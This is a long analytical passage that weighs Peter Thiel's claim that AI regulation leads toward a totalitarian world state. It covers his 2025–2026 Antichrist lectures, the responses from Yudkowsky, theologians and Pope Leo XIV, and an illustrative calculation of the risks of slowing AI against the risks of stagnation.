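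Most AI law is much more modest. The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets rules for risky ones. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must test them for serious risks and report serious incidents, or face fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. A world state would presumably want to control military and national-security uses first, but the Act exempts them.

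Thiel replies that national regulators can, in practice, bind the whole world. He told Douthat that other countries defer to the FDA on drugs and to America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission on reactors. He said nobody could design a small modular reactor and simply build it in Argentina, because people would not trust the Argentine regulator.

This is partly right about drugs. But Thiel gave Cowen a commercial reason for it, which is that Americans pay much more for medicines, so a drug that cannot be sold in the United States may not be worth developing. Other governments can still decide differently. AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine went to more than 170 countries without FDA authorization. Argentina is a poor example, because in 2014 it began building a small modular reactor of its own design under its own regulator, and the project stalled largely for lack of money. China has operated a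 modular reactor commercially since 2023.

AI companies can also refuse to follow the strictest regulator. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the European Union, citing uncertainty about the rules, and released them elsewhere. Thiel's precedents show that a large market can slow a technology well beyond its borders without a world government, and that one country can reverse the slowdown. In 2025, for example, President Trump ordered the US nuclear regulator to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

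### Would fear win consent?

Douthat doubted that fear of AI or climate change was anywhere near strong enough to make the world submit to a single ruler. He argued that a burst of dangerous progress, like the building of the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, would have to come first. Thiel answered that environmentalism was already very powerful in Europe, though he didn't know whether it could produce a world state. He added that the world had submitted to "peace and safetyism" for fifty years. That explains slow progress under many governments, but it doesn't answer Douthat's question about how permanent rule by a single government would come about.

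Douthat's objection also counts against Thiel's advice. If people will accept a world state only after a terrifying burst of progress, accelerating AI makes that state more likely. Safety work that prevents a disaster reduces the risk by leaving less panic for a would-be ruler to exploit.

The early nuclear age is a good test of this argument, since fear was intense and the danger was obvious. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control all dangerous atomic activity. The Soviet Union refused, largely because it expected the Americans to dominate the authority. Thiel and Wolfe present President Kennedy's June 1963 speech as a revival of the one-world project. The speech led to a treaty that August banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Both governments feared nuclear war, but their fear of each other kept the agreement narrow.

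Cowen raised a similar objection to Thiel, that the world seemed more likely to break up into a disorderly feudalism than to unite. Thiel replied that he too would have expected chaos after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but that the Patriot Act and close monitoring of money followed instead, to the point where it is hard even to have an illegal Swiss bank account. This is his best evidence that fear can lead people to accept surveillance, and financial monitoring did spread across borders. But it spread after an actual attack, and the states that do the monitoring remained as independent as before.

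AI progress in 2026 looks much more like the burst Douthat had in mind than the progress people had seen when he and Thiel spoke. Even so, Amodei's call for a slower pace is far from a call for world government.

### Would limits on AI stop everything else?

Thiel has several reasons for expecting a world state to be totalitarian. He told the Hoover Institution that such a state would have no outside check and that people could not leave, so it would be "like East Germany with no escape." Taxes would rise, he argued, because nobody could move to avoid them. When Robinson, his interviewer, suggested that a large government could leave most decisions to smaller units, Thiel replied that once people treat a danger as absolute, decisions about it have to be made at the top. He also told Cowen that a force powerful enough to stop AI could probably destroy the world.

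These are good reasons to fear a world state, but they don't show that stopping a single technology requires one. Nuclear arms control is a counterexample. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, but kept the right to nuclear power. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s; today nine do. The inspections did not lead to a world state, and computing and biotechnology advanced enormously in the same decades.

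But the limits also affected technology other than bombs. American scientists on Project Orion were designing a spacecraft that would ride on a series of nuclear explosions. The test ban of 1963 made the spacecraft illegal to fly, and the project ended within two years. Arms control blocked a technology that might have opened the solar system to exploration, which is the kind of loss Thiel has in mind. A halt to advanced AI could block much more, because researchers use AI in almost every science.

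How far the limits spread depends on what governments have to control. Uranium is scarce and enrichment plants are hard to hide. Advanced chips can be controlled in a similar way for now, because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. While that lasts, governments can restrict the largest AI projects without watching everyone. The strictest advocates of AI limits also don't want to stop technology in general. Yudkowsky, for example, has criticized the FDA for much the same reasons as Thiel.

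Thiel accepts some international rules. He told Cowen he would like many nations, with people free to move between them and a transnational order too weak to control them all, though he admitted that this vision contains paradoxes. A chip treaty might be compatible with it, but he hasn't said how strong an international body could become before he would call it a one-world state.

### Could it last?

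Permanence matters a great deal to the argument, because on Bostrom's reasoning about delay and extinction, a halt of a few centuries would lose very little of the long future. Yet Thiel often says that a world state would fail. He told Robinson that it "doesn't quite work", and that AI might still go mad under a fantastic communist government. In the Paris lecture that Bullard reconstructs, he expected such a regime to end in an explosion of violence. He and Wolfe likewise write that the world government in the Japanese comic *One Piece* cannot last, though it has already ruled for 800 years. Their position seems to be that a world state would lead to Armageddon anyway. It would then be terrible because of the catastrophe that follows, and Thiel has to show that it makes catastrophe more likely than unrestricted AI does.

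The economist Bryan Caplan makes a better case for permanence in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008). Totalitarian states have tended to fall or soften because a new leader lost faith in the system or because people could see better lives abroad. Under a world government, there would be no other countries to compare with, and new technology might help rulers control the succession. Caplan guessed there was a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more.

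AI could make such a regime much more durable. Douthat noted that the dictatorships of the twentieth century could not know what was going on everywhere. AI can read every message and watch every camera, and machines might one day replace the soldiers and officials who could refuse an order. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI could preserve a regime's goals for millions of years, since AI systems can copy those goals exactly and need not die. A world state that banned advanced AI for everyone, including itself, would give up its best means of lasting. A world state that kept AI for itself and banned it for everyone else would be far more dangerous, and it could exist only if somebody had built the AI first.

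Douthat suggested that the Antichrist might stop all further progress but welcome the surveillance and military tools that Thiel's own company Palantir had already built. Thiel replied, "I obviously don't think that that's what I'm doing." He did not explain what would keep such tools out of a tyrant's hands. In a 2004 paper, he had even proposed "the secret coordination of the world's intelligence services" as the path to an American peace. Palaver told Bullard that Thiel may be hedging by keeping a stake on every side.

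Thiel has also said that AI tends to centralize power. He asked Cowen why people can't call AI communist if crypto is libertarian, and said that AI's enormous returns to scale made him uncomfortable. He doesn't think the outcome is fixed, because in the 1960s people expected computers to centralize power, and in the 1990s they expected computers to disperse it. That is a fair reason for doubt, but it doesn't justify assuming that faster AI will protect people from a world state.

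### Does AI safety work lead there?

Much AI safety work has no connection with world government. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour before its release, for example, doesn't require any country to give up power. Some work in the field aims to prevent the outcome Thiel fears. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize a state, and proposes safeguards. People in this field worry about the Antichrist under a secular name, although Thiel told Robinson that no one does. Caplan's chapter appeared in a book that Bostrom co-edited, and the usual definition of existential risk already includes permanent tyranny.

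His claim is more plausible as a warning about how policy can escalate. If people believe that one mistake anywhere could kill everyone, every gap in the rules becomes a reason to want a stronger authority. The warning applies much more to a global ban than to safety tests or the EU's law.

### An illustrative comparison

A simple calculation, offered only as an illustration, shows what the two sides have to estimate. Suppose that a catastrophe destroys all the value of the future. Slowing AI then pays if:

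fall in catastrophe risk > (added chance of permanent stagnation × share of value lost) + cost of delay

Suppose slowing AI cuts the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, permanent stagnation would lose 90 percent of the future's value, and delay itself would lose 0.1 points. If slowing AI adds 2 points to the chance of permanent stagnation, the total expected loss is 1.9 points, so slowing is worthwhile. It is no longer worthwhile if it adds 10 points, because the loss rises to 9.1. The break-even point is an added chance of stagnation of about 5.4 points, which is more than Caplan's estimate of the chance of a lasting totalitarian world government from all causes.

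Thiel gives no such numbers. If a world state would end in Armageddon, as he believes, the loss would rise from 90 to 100 percent, but the break-even point would fall only to 4.9. The result depends much more on how much a particular policy reduces the risk of catastrophe and how likely it is to produce a world state. A policy that cuts the risk by only 1 point fails once it adds more than 1 point to the chance of permanent stagnation. A testing law might reduce the risk only slightly but add almost nothing to the chance of tyranny, while an indefinite global ban could change both a great deal. And if AI itself makes permanent tyranny easier, slowing it could reduce that chance too.

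## The Antichrist lectures and the dispute over AI regulation, 2025–2026

Between September 2025 and October 2026, Thiel made this argument in lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco, Paris, Rome and Nashville, most of them private. At first he described a type of person, but by the end he was attacking critics of AI by name, including the pope.

### San Francisco

The ACTS 17 Collective, a group that promotes Christianity in Silicon Valley, hosted four talks of about two hours each at the Commonwealth Club in September and October 2025. USC Dornsife reported that the talks were not to be recorded or published, but recordings leaked. *The Washington Post* worked from the audio. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘*, by a critic of Thiel who also obtained transcripts, says that Reuters and *The Guardian* confirmed them too. In one passage, Thiel offered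 to hear out anyone who could sincerely argue that Donald Trump was the Antichrist. His spokesman explained the passage to the *Post* and did not deny it.

Thiel made his best-known remark on the first night. He said that in the 17th or 18th century the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist like Dr. Strangelove, but that today he would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and "someone like Greta or Eliezer". He meant the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a treaty to stop the development of superhuman AI. AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025) reports that he also called such people "legionnaires of the Antichrist". Lichtenberg takes this to mean unwitting foot soldiers who build institutions that a later tyrant could use.

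By saying "someone like" Yudkowsky, Thiel was describing a type, and Yudkowsky himself does not meet Thiel's other criteria. Thiel said the Antichrist has only one lifetime to conquer the world and so must start young, probably by about 33, the age at which Christ died. Yudkowsky was 46, and he does not want to stop all science.

Thiel thought that parts of a world government already existed. He described an "incredible machinery of tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture", and complained that it had become hard to hide one's money. One of his examples was the Common Reporting Standard, under which more than a hundred governments exchange information about foreigners' bank accounts. But Thiel acknowledged that the United States has never joined, and a system that the richest country can ignore falls well short of a world government. He also admitted that his own companies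 had become entangled with the state. He said PayPal "got co-opted" after setting out to evade such controls.

He was still pursuing the theme a year later. The Christian Post's *4 highlights from Peter Thiel’s leaked ‘Antichrist’ lectures* (2026) reports that he predicted the Antichrist will "abolish financial freedom". The idea comes from Revelation 13, in which nobody can buy or sell without the mark of the beast.

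### Yudkowsky and effective altruism

Thiel helped start Yudkowsky's career. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* quotes *The Optimist*, a book about OpenAI's Sam Altman, which says that Thiel began funding Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute in 2005. The next year he, Yudkowsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil launched the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the future of AI. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, aimed to ensure that machines smarter than humans would be friendly to humans, which suited Thiel because he wanted such machines built. The founders of DeepMind approached him around the 2010 summit, and Founders Fund became one of their first backers. In 2013 Thiel gave a keynote speech at an early conference of effective altruists.

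Thiel described his break with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in a speech at the Oxford Union in January 2023. He said that by about 2015 its people no longer seemed to be working hard on AI and had grown gloomy about it. In his account, they had gone in fifteen years from transhumanists, who want technology to transform human beings, to Luddites. He saw a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, published on April Fools' Day 2022 but sincere in its pessimism, as the final proof. Yudkowsky announced a strategy of "death with dignity" because he thought humanity was very unlikely to solve the problem of AI alignment in time.

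By late 2023 he had begun to see the movement as a threat to the companies building AI. *The Optimist* recounts that shortly before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman that November, Thiel warned him that Yudkowsky had "programmed" half his staff. In Nashville in 2026 he said that effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI" (quoted by Tuddenham from recordings Politico obtained).

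This history explains Thiel's contempt better than it supports his conclusion. He treats Yudkowsky's pessimism as a symptom of decline, but Yudkowsky became pessimistic because he decided that controlling a superhuman AI was harder than he had thought and that less time was left. Yudkowsky may be wrong on both points, but showing that would take an argument about AI, and "brainwashed" only describes how people came to agree with him.

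In response to the lectures, Yudkowsky told the *Post* that, as he understood it, authorities in several Christian denominations did not consider Thiel's view of AI regulation compatible with conventional Christian belief.

### Rome and the theologians

In March 2026 Thiel brought the lectures to Rome, a short walk from the Vatican. *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (Bove, 2026) names the organisers as the Cluny Institute, housed at the Catholic University of America, and an Italian cultural association with ties to the far right. National Catholic Reporter reports that the Catholic universities first associated with the event later denied any official involvement. Italian politicians attacked his "scandalous ideas" in parliament and asked for more openness about the government's dealings with Palantir.

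Paolo Benanti, a priest who has advised two popes on AI, replied with an essay whose title asked whether Thiel should burn at the stake for an "American heresy", in the English version given by The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel’s Antichrist Circus Smacked Down in Rome*. Benanti called Thiel "above all a political theologian" and saw in his ideas a radical form of Western individualism and competition. According to e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (2026), he also compared Thiel's plan to a "theological regime change". *Avvenire*, the Italian bishops' newspaper, made a sharper objection, complaining that Thiel's Antichrist label was broad enough to fit "anyone who places limits on unlimited progress".

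Thiel answered in July with "The Pope and the Antichrist", a *First Things* essay he wrote with Sam Wolfe. Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) reprints a long extract. The essay contends that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living at the end of time and left clues about whom he suspected of being the Antichrist. It considers his successor, Francis, before settling on Hans Küng, a liberal Swiss theologian who died in 2021. Küng taught at Tübingen, the university that gives the Antichrist an honorary doctorate in Solovyov's story, and promoted a global ethic that would bring peace among nations through peace among religions.

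The clues are weak, and the essay acknowledges that the Tübingen detail may have amused Benedict because he had taught there himself. Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) argues that Thiel misunderstands Benedict altogether. The choice of Küng also does little to support the case against AI regulation. Küng wanted religions to talk to one another, and his global ethic had no police, inspectors or courts. If that is enough to make someone resemble the Antichrist, the accusation is no longer about coercive world government.

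In *Corrupting the Katechon*, the theologian Douglas Farrow disputes the choice between the Antichrist and Armageddon on which Thiel bases his whole argument. Farrow says that in the Bible the Antichrist brings about Armageddon and meets his end in it, so Christians cannot hope to avoid both by inventing things. He thinks Thiel has cast the technology entrepreneur as the katechon, the restrainer of the Antichrist, and asks why Thiel and Wolfe show so little interest in Christ. He agrees with them that fear of experiment is no solution, but asks whose prudence should guide experiment instead. That question is the useful one for readers who don't share the faith, because it applies to the head of an AI company as much as to a regulator.

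### The pope and China

Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026. Hale (2026) writes in *A Useful Idiot for the Chinese Communists* that Leo asks governments in it for binding limits on AI, above all on the battlefield. ChinaTechNews reports in *Peter Thiel Accuses Pope Leo XIV of Acting as a 'Chinese Communist Agent'* (2026) that Leo calls for tighter international rules, says AI should be "disarmed", and warns against leaving it in the hands of a few.

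On June 30, at the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado, Thiel said Pope Leo was in effect "working for the Chinese Communists". *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026) makes clear that he was accusing Leo of helping China inadvertently, and the audience laughed. Thiel repeated the point in his September interview with the publisher Döpfner, quoted in *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo’s call to regulate AI helps China* (Constantin, 2026). He said the Chinese Communist Party "is not going to listen to the pope", whereas Americans might. He called Leo a "useful idiot" for the party, but conceded that this might be too harsh.

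If a limit on AI slows American companies but not Chinese ones, the United States loses ground in a race that Thiel thinks it must win. This argument doesn't depend on his claims about the Antichrist or world government, and many people who have no interest in prophecy agree with it. It is a serious objection to a strict ban that only the United States adopts.

The argument from competition with China is much weaker against modest rules. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months, so the United States could slow down somewhat to work on safety without falling behind. Some rules, such as a requirement to protect models from theft, would even help it compete. China also regulates AI for its own reasons, and since 2023 it has required providers of public chatbots to meet content rules and, in many cases, to pass a security assessment. And if Yudkowsky is right that nobody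 can yet control a superhuman AI, it matters little which country builds one first.

The China argument is also hard to reconcile with Thiel's fear of global agreements. If the problem with a limit is that only one side obeys it, the natural remedy is an agreement that binds both, with inspections. The encyclical calls for international rules, which is at least an attempt at that remedy. But Thiel fears that an international body with power over AI will grow into a one-world state. His separate objections to national and international limits therefore apply, together, to almost every serious limit on AI.

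A person can consistently think that a one-sided limit is foolish and a global one dangerous, but the two objections weaken each other. The surer Thiel is that Beijing will ignore appeals for restraint, the less reason he has to expect it to submit to a world government. He could answer that the race comes first and that a frightened world will unite later, perhaps after an accident. He could also say that the winner of the race might rule everyone else, but then winning is itself a route to the one-world state. Farrow sees this danger when he says that Thiel apparently wants one dominant power, America, to restrain another, China, even if America comes to resemble China in the process.

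A treaty between the United States and China that allowed inspections but gave no authority over either country's other affairs would answer the first objection and might avoid the second.

### Nashville and the question of motive

The Nashville series ran on four Mondays from September 28 to October 19, 2026, at the Grand Lodge of Tennessee, a Masonic hall. The lectures lasted about six hours in total, according to Motycka in *Thiel’s 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*. The screen displayed the logos of *The Pamphleteer*, a local publication, and Meriwether Academy, a school. Smiley, who attended, says in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* (2026) that guards took away even paper notebooks and pens on the first night. Recordings of the lectures leaked again.

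This time Thiel attacked his opponents' motives. He said Barack Obama and Pope Leo both wanted to use AI's unpopularity to make themselves more popular. Obama had been urging Democrats to prepare a clear plan for AI, which Thiel attributed to the party's lack of other ideas. He said Leo needed a distraction from the Church's sexual abuse scandals. According to Hale (2026), in *The Global Capital of Protestantism*, Thiel called the Catholic Church a dubious ally on the last night and told the city to get over its inferiority complex "and fight".

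His critics make a similar charge against him. Lichtenberg notes that the Antichrist closely resembles Thiel's would-be regulators, and says that Palantir's business depends on light oversight. David Gibson of Fordham University told National Catholic Reporter that Thiel reacts this way to anyone who would limit what he wants.

A speaker's motives don't determine whether he is right. Thiel could profit from weak regulation and still be correct about where strong regulation leads, and Leo could gain popularity from an encyclical whose advice is sound. Thiel also complained about the regulation of drugs and nuclear power long before the current AI boom, and his interest in the katechon goes back to the 1990s. Motives matter more when listeners have to trust a speaker's judgment, and much of Thiel's case depends on that trust. Nobody can measure how close the world is to a single government,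 and Thiel has billions of dollars at stake in the policies that follow from his estimate.

Lichtenberg also objects that the religious framing ends discussion. Massimo Faggioli, a theologian at Villanova University, told National Catholic Reporter that Thiel thinks as if at war, so that "whoever is not working with us is working for the enemy". Thiel has a partial defence, because he says the pope is not an agent of Beijing, and an unwitting legionnaire of the Antichrist can be sincere. But someone who supports safety tests and opposes a global ban can't learn from a warning about the Antichrist where Thiel would draw the line between the two.

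Sympathetic readers think the religious language serves a purpose. ReligiousLiberty.TV reads Thiel as a realist about power, who has noticed that dangerous forms of control usually "present themselves as rescue". This is sensible to watch for, since emergency powers have often outlived their emergencies, and Solovyov's charming, peace-loving tyrant illustrates it better than a monster would. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel and has known him for almost 25 years, appeals to Thiel's record. He says that such talk from an ordinary investor would be easy to dismiss, but that Thiel made the first investment in Facebook and wrote Silicon Valley's first cheque to Trump. Few others were making those bets, and both paid off. That is a good reason to hear Thiel out, though spotting a company or a candidate early is a different skill from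 forecasting the end of the world, and Lonsdale shares some of his financial interests.

Thiel's views also matter because of his ties to Vice President JD Vance. He once employed Vance at an investment firm and later gave $15 million to support his 2022 Senate campaign. In 2025, Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation was the danger. This resembles Thiel's argument, but the resemblance doesn't prove that Vance got it from him. Hale, a committed defender of Pope Leo XIV, reports in *JD Vance’s Top Donor Suggests Pope Leo XIV is Tool of Antichrist* that Thiel suggested in San Francisco that he had encouraged Vance to ignore the pope's moral advice. Vance told an interviewer in 2026 that he sometimes agrees with Thiel and sometimes doesn't.

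### What Thiel has said he opposes

Accounts of the lectures often list more enemies than Thiel himself has named. In on-the-record interviews, he has rejected any pause in AI development, global compute governance and the pope's call for regulation. He has also complained for years about the American regulators of drugs and nuclear power. The leaked recordings add international tax reporting, financial surveillance and sanctions to the list.

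Lichtenberg gives the European Union's AI Act, the Paris climate agreement and outside audits of OpenAI as examples of what Thiel's theology condemns. These are reasonable guesses, but Lichtenberg quotes no statement from Thiel on any of them. Thiel has attacked the people who call for AI regulation far more often than he has discussed the text of any AI law, so it is hard to say which safety rules, if any, he would accept.

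### Amodei's proposal to slow down

Amodei called for a slower pace in the same month that the Nashville lectures began, and Altman and Musk backed the call. As Tuddenham observes, Thiel's position now sets him apart from the people building the technology.

None of the three is a Luddite. They run companies that compete to build the most powerful AI, and Amodei asked for slower progress, which is far from stopping science. The self-interest charge is also weaker against someone who proposes to delay his own products, although the leading companies would lose less if their rivals slowed down too.

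Thiel's China argument applies to the proposal, because a slowdown agreed among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. How much that matters depends on how long the slowdown lasts. His warning about escalation applies too. A company that keeps to a slower pace risks losing customers to one that doesn't, so the companies may come to want a government to enforce the deal, and then a treaty to bring in China. But each of those steps would need separate consent from people with strong reasons to refuse, and Amodei's call for companies to slow down does not commit anyone to either step.
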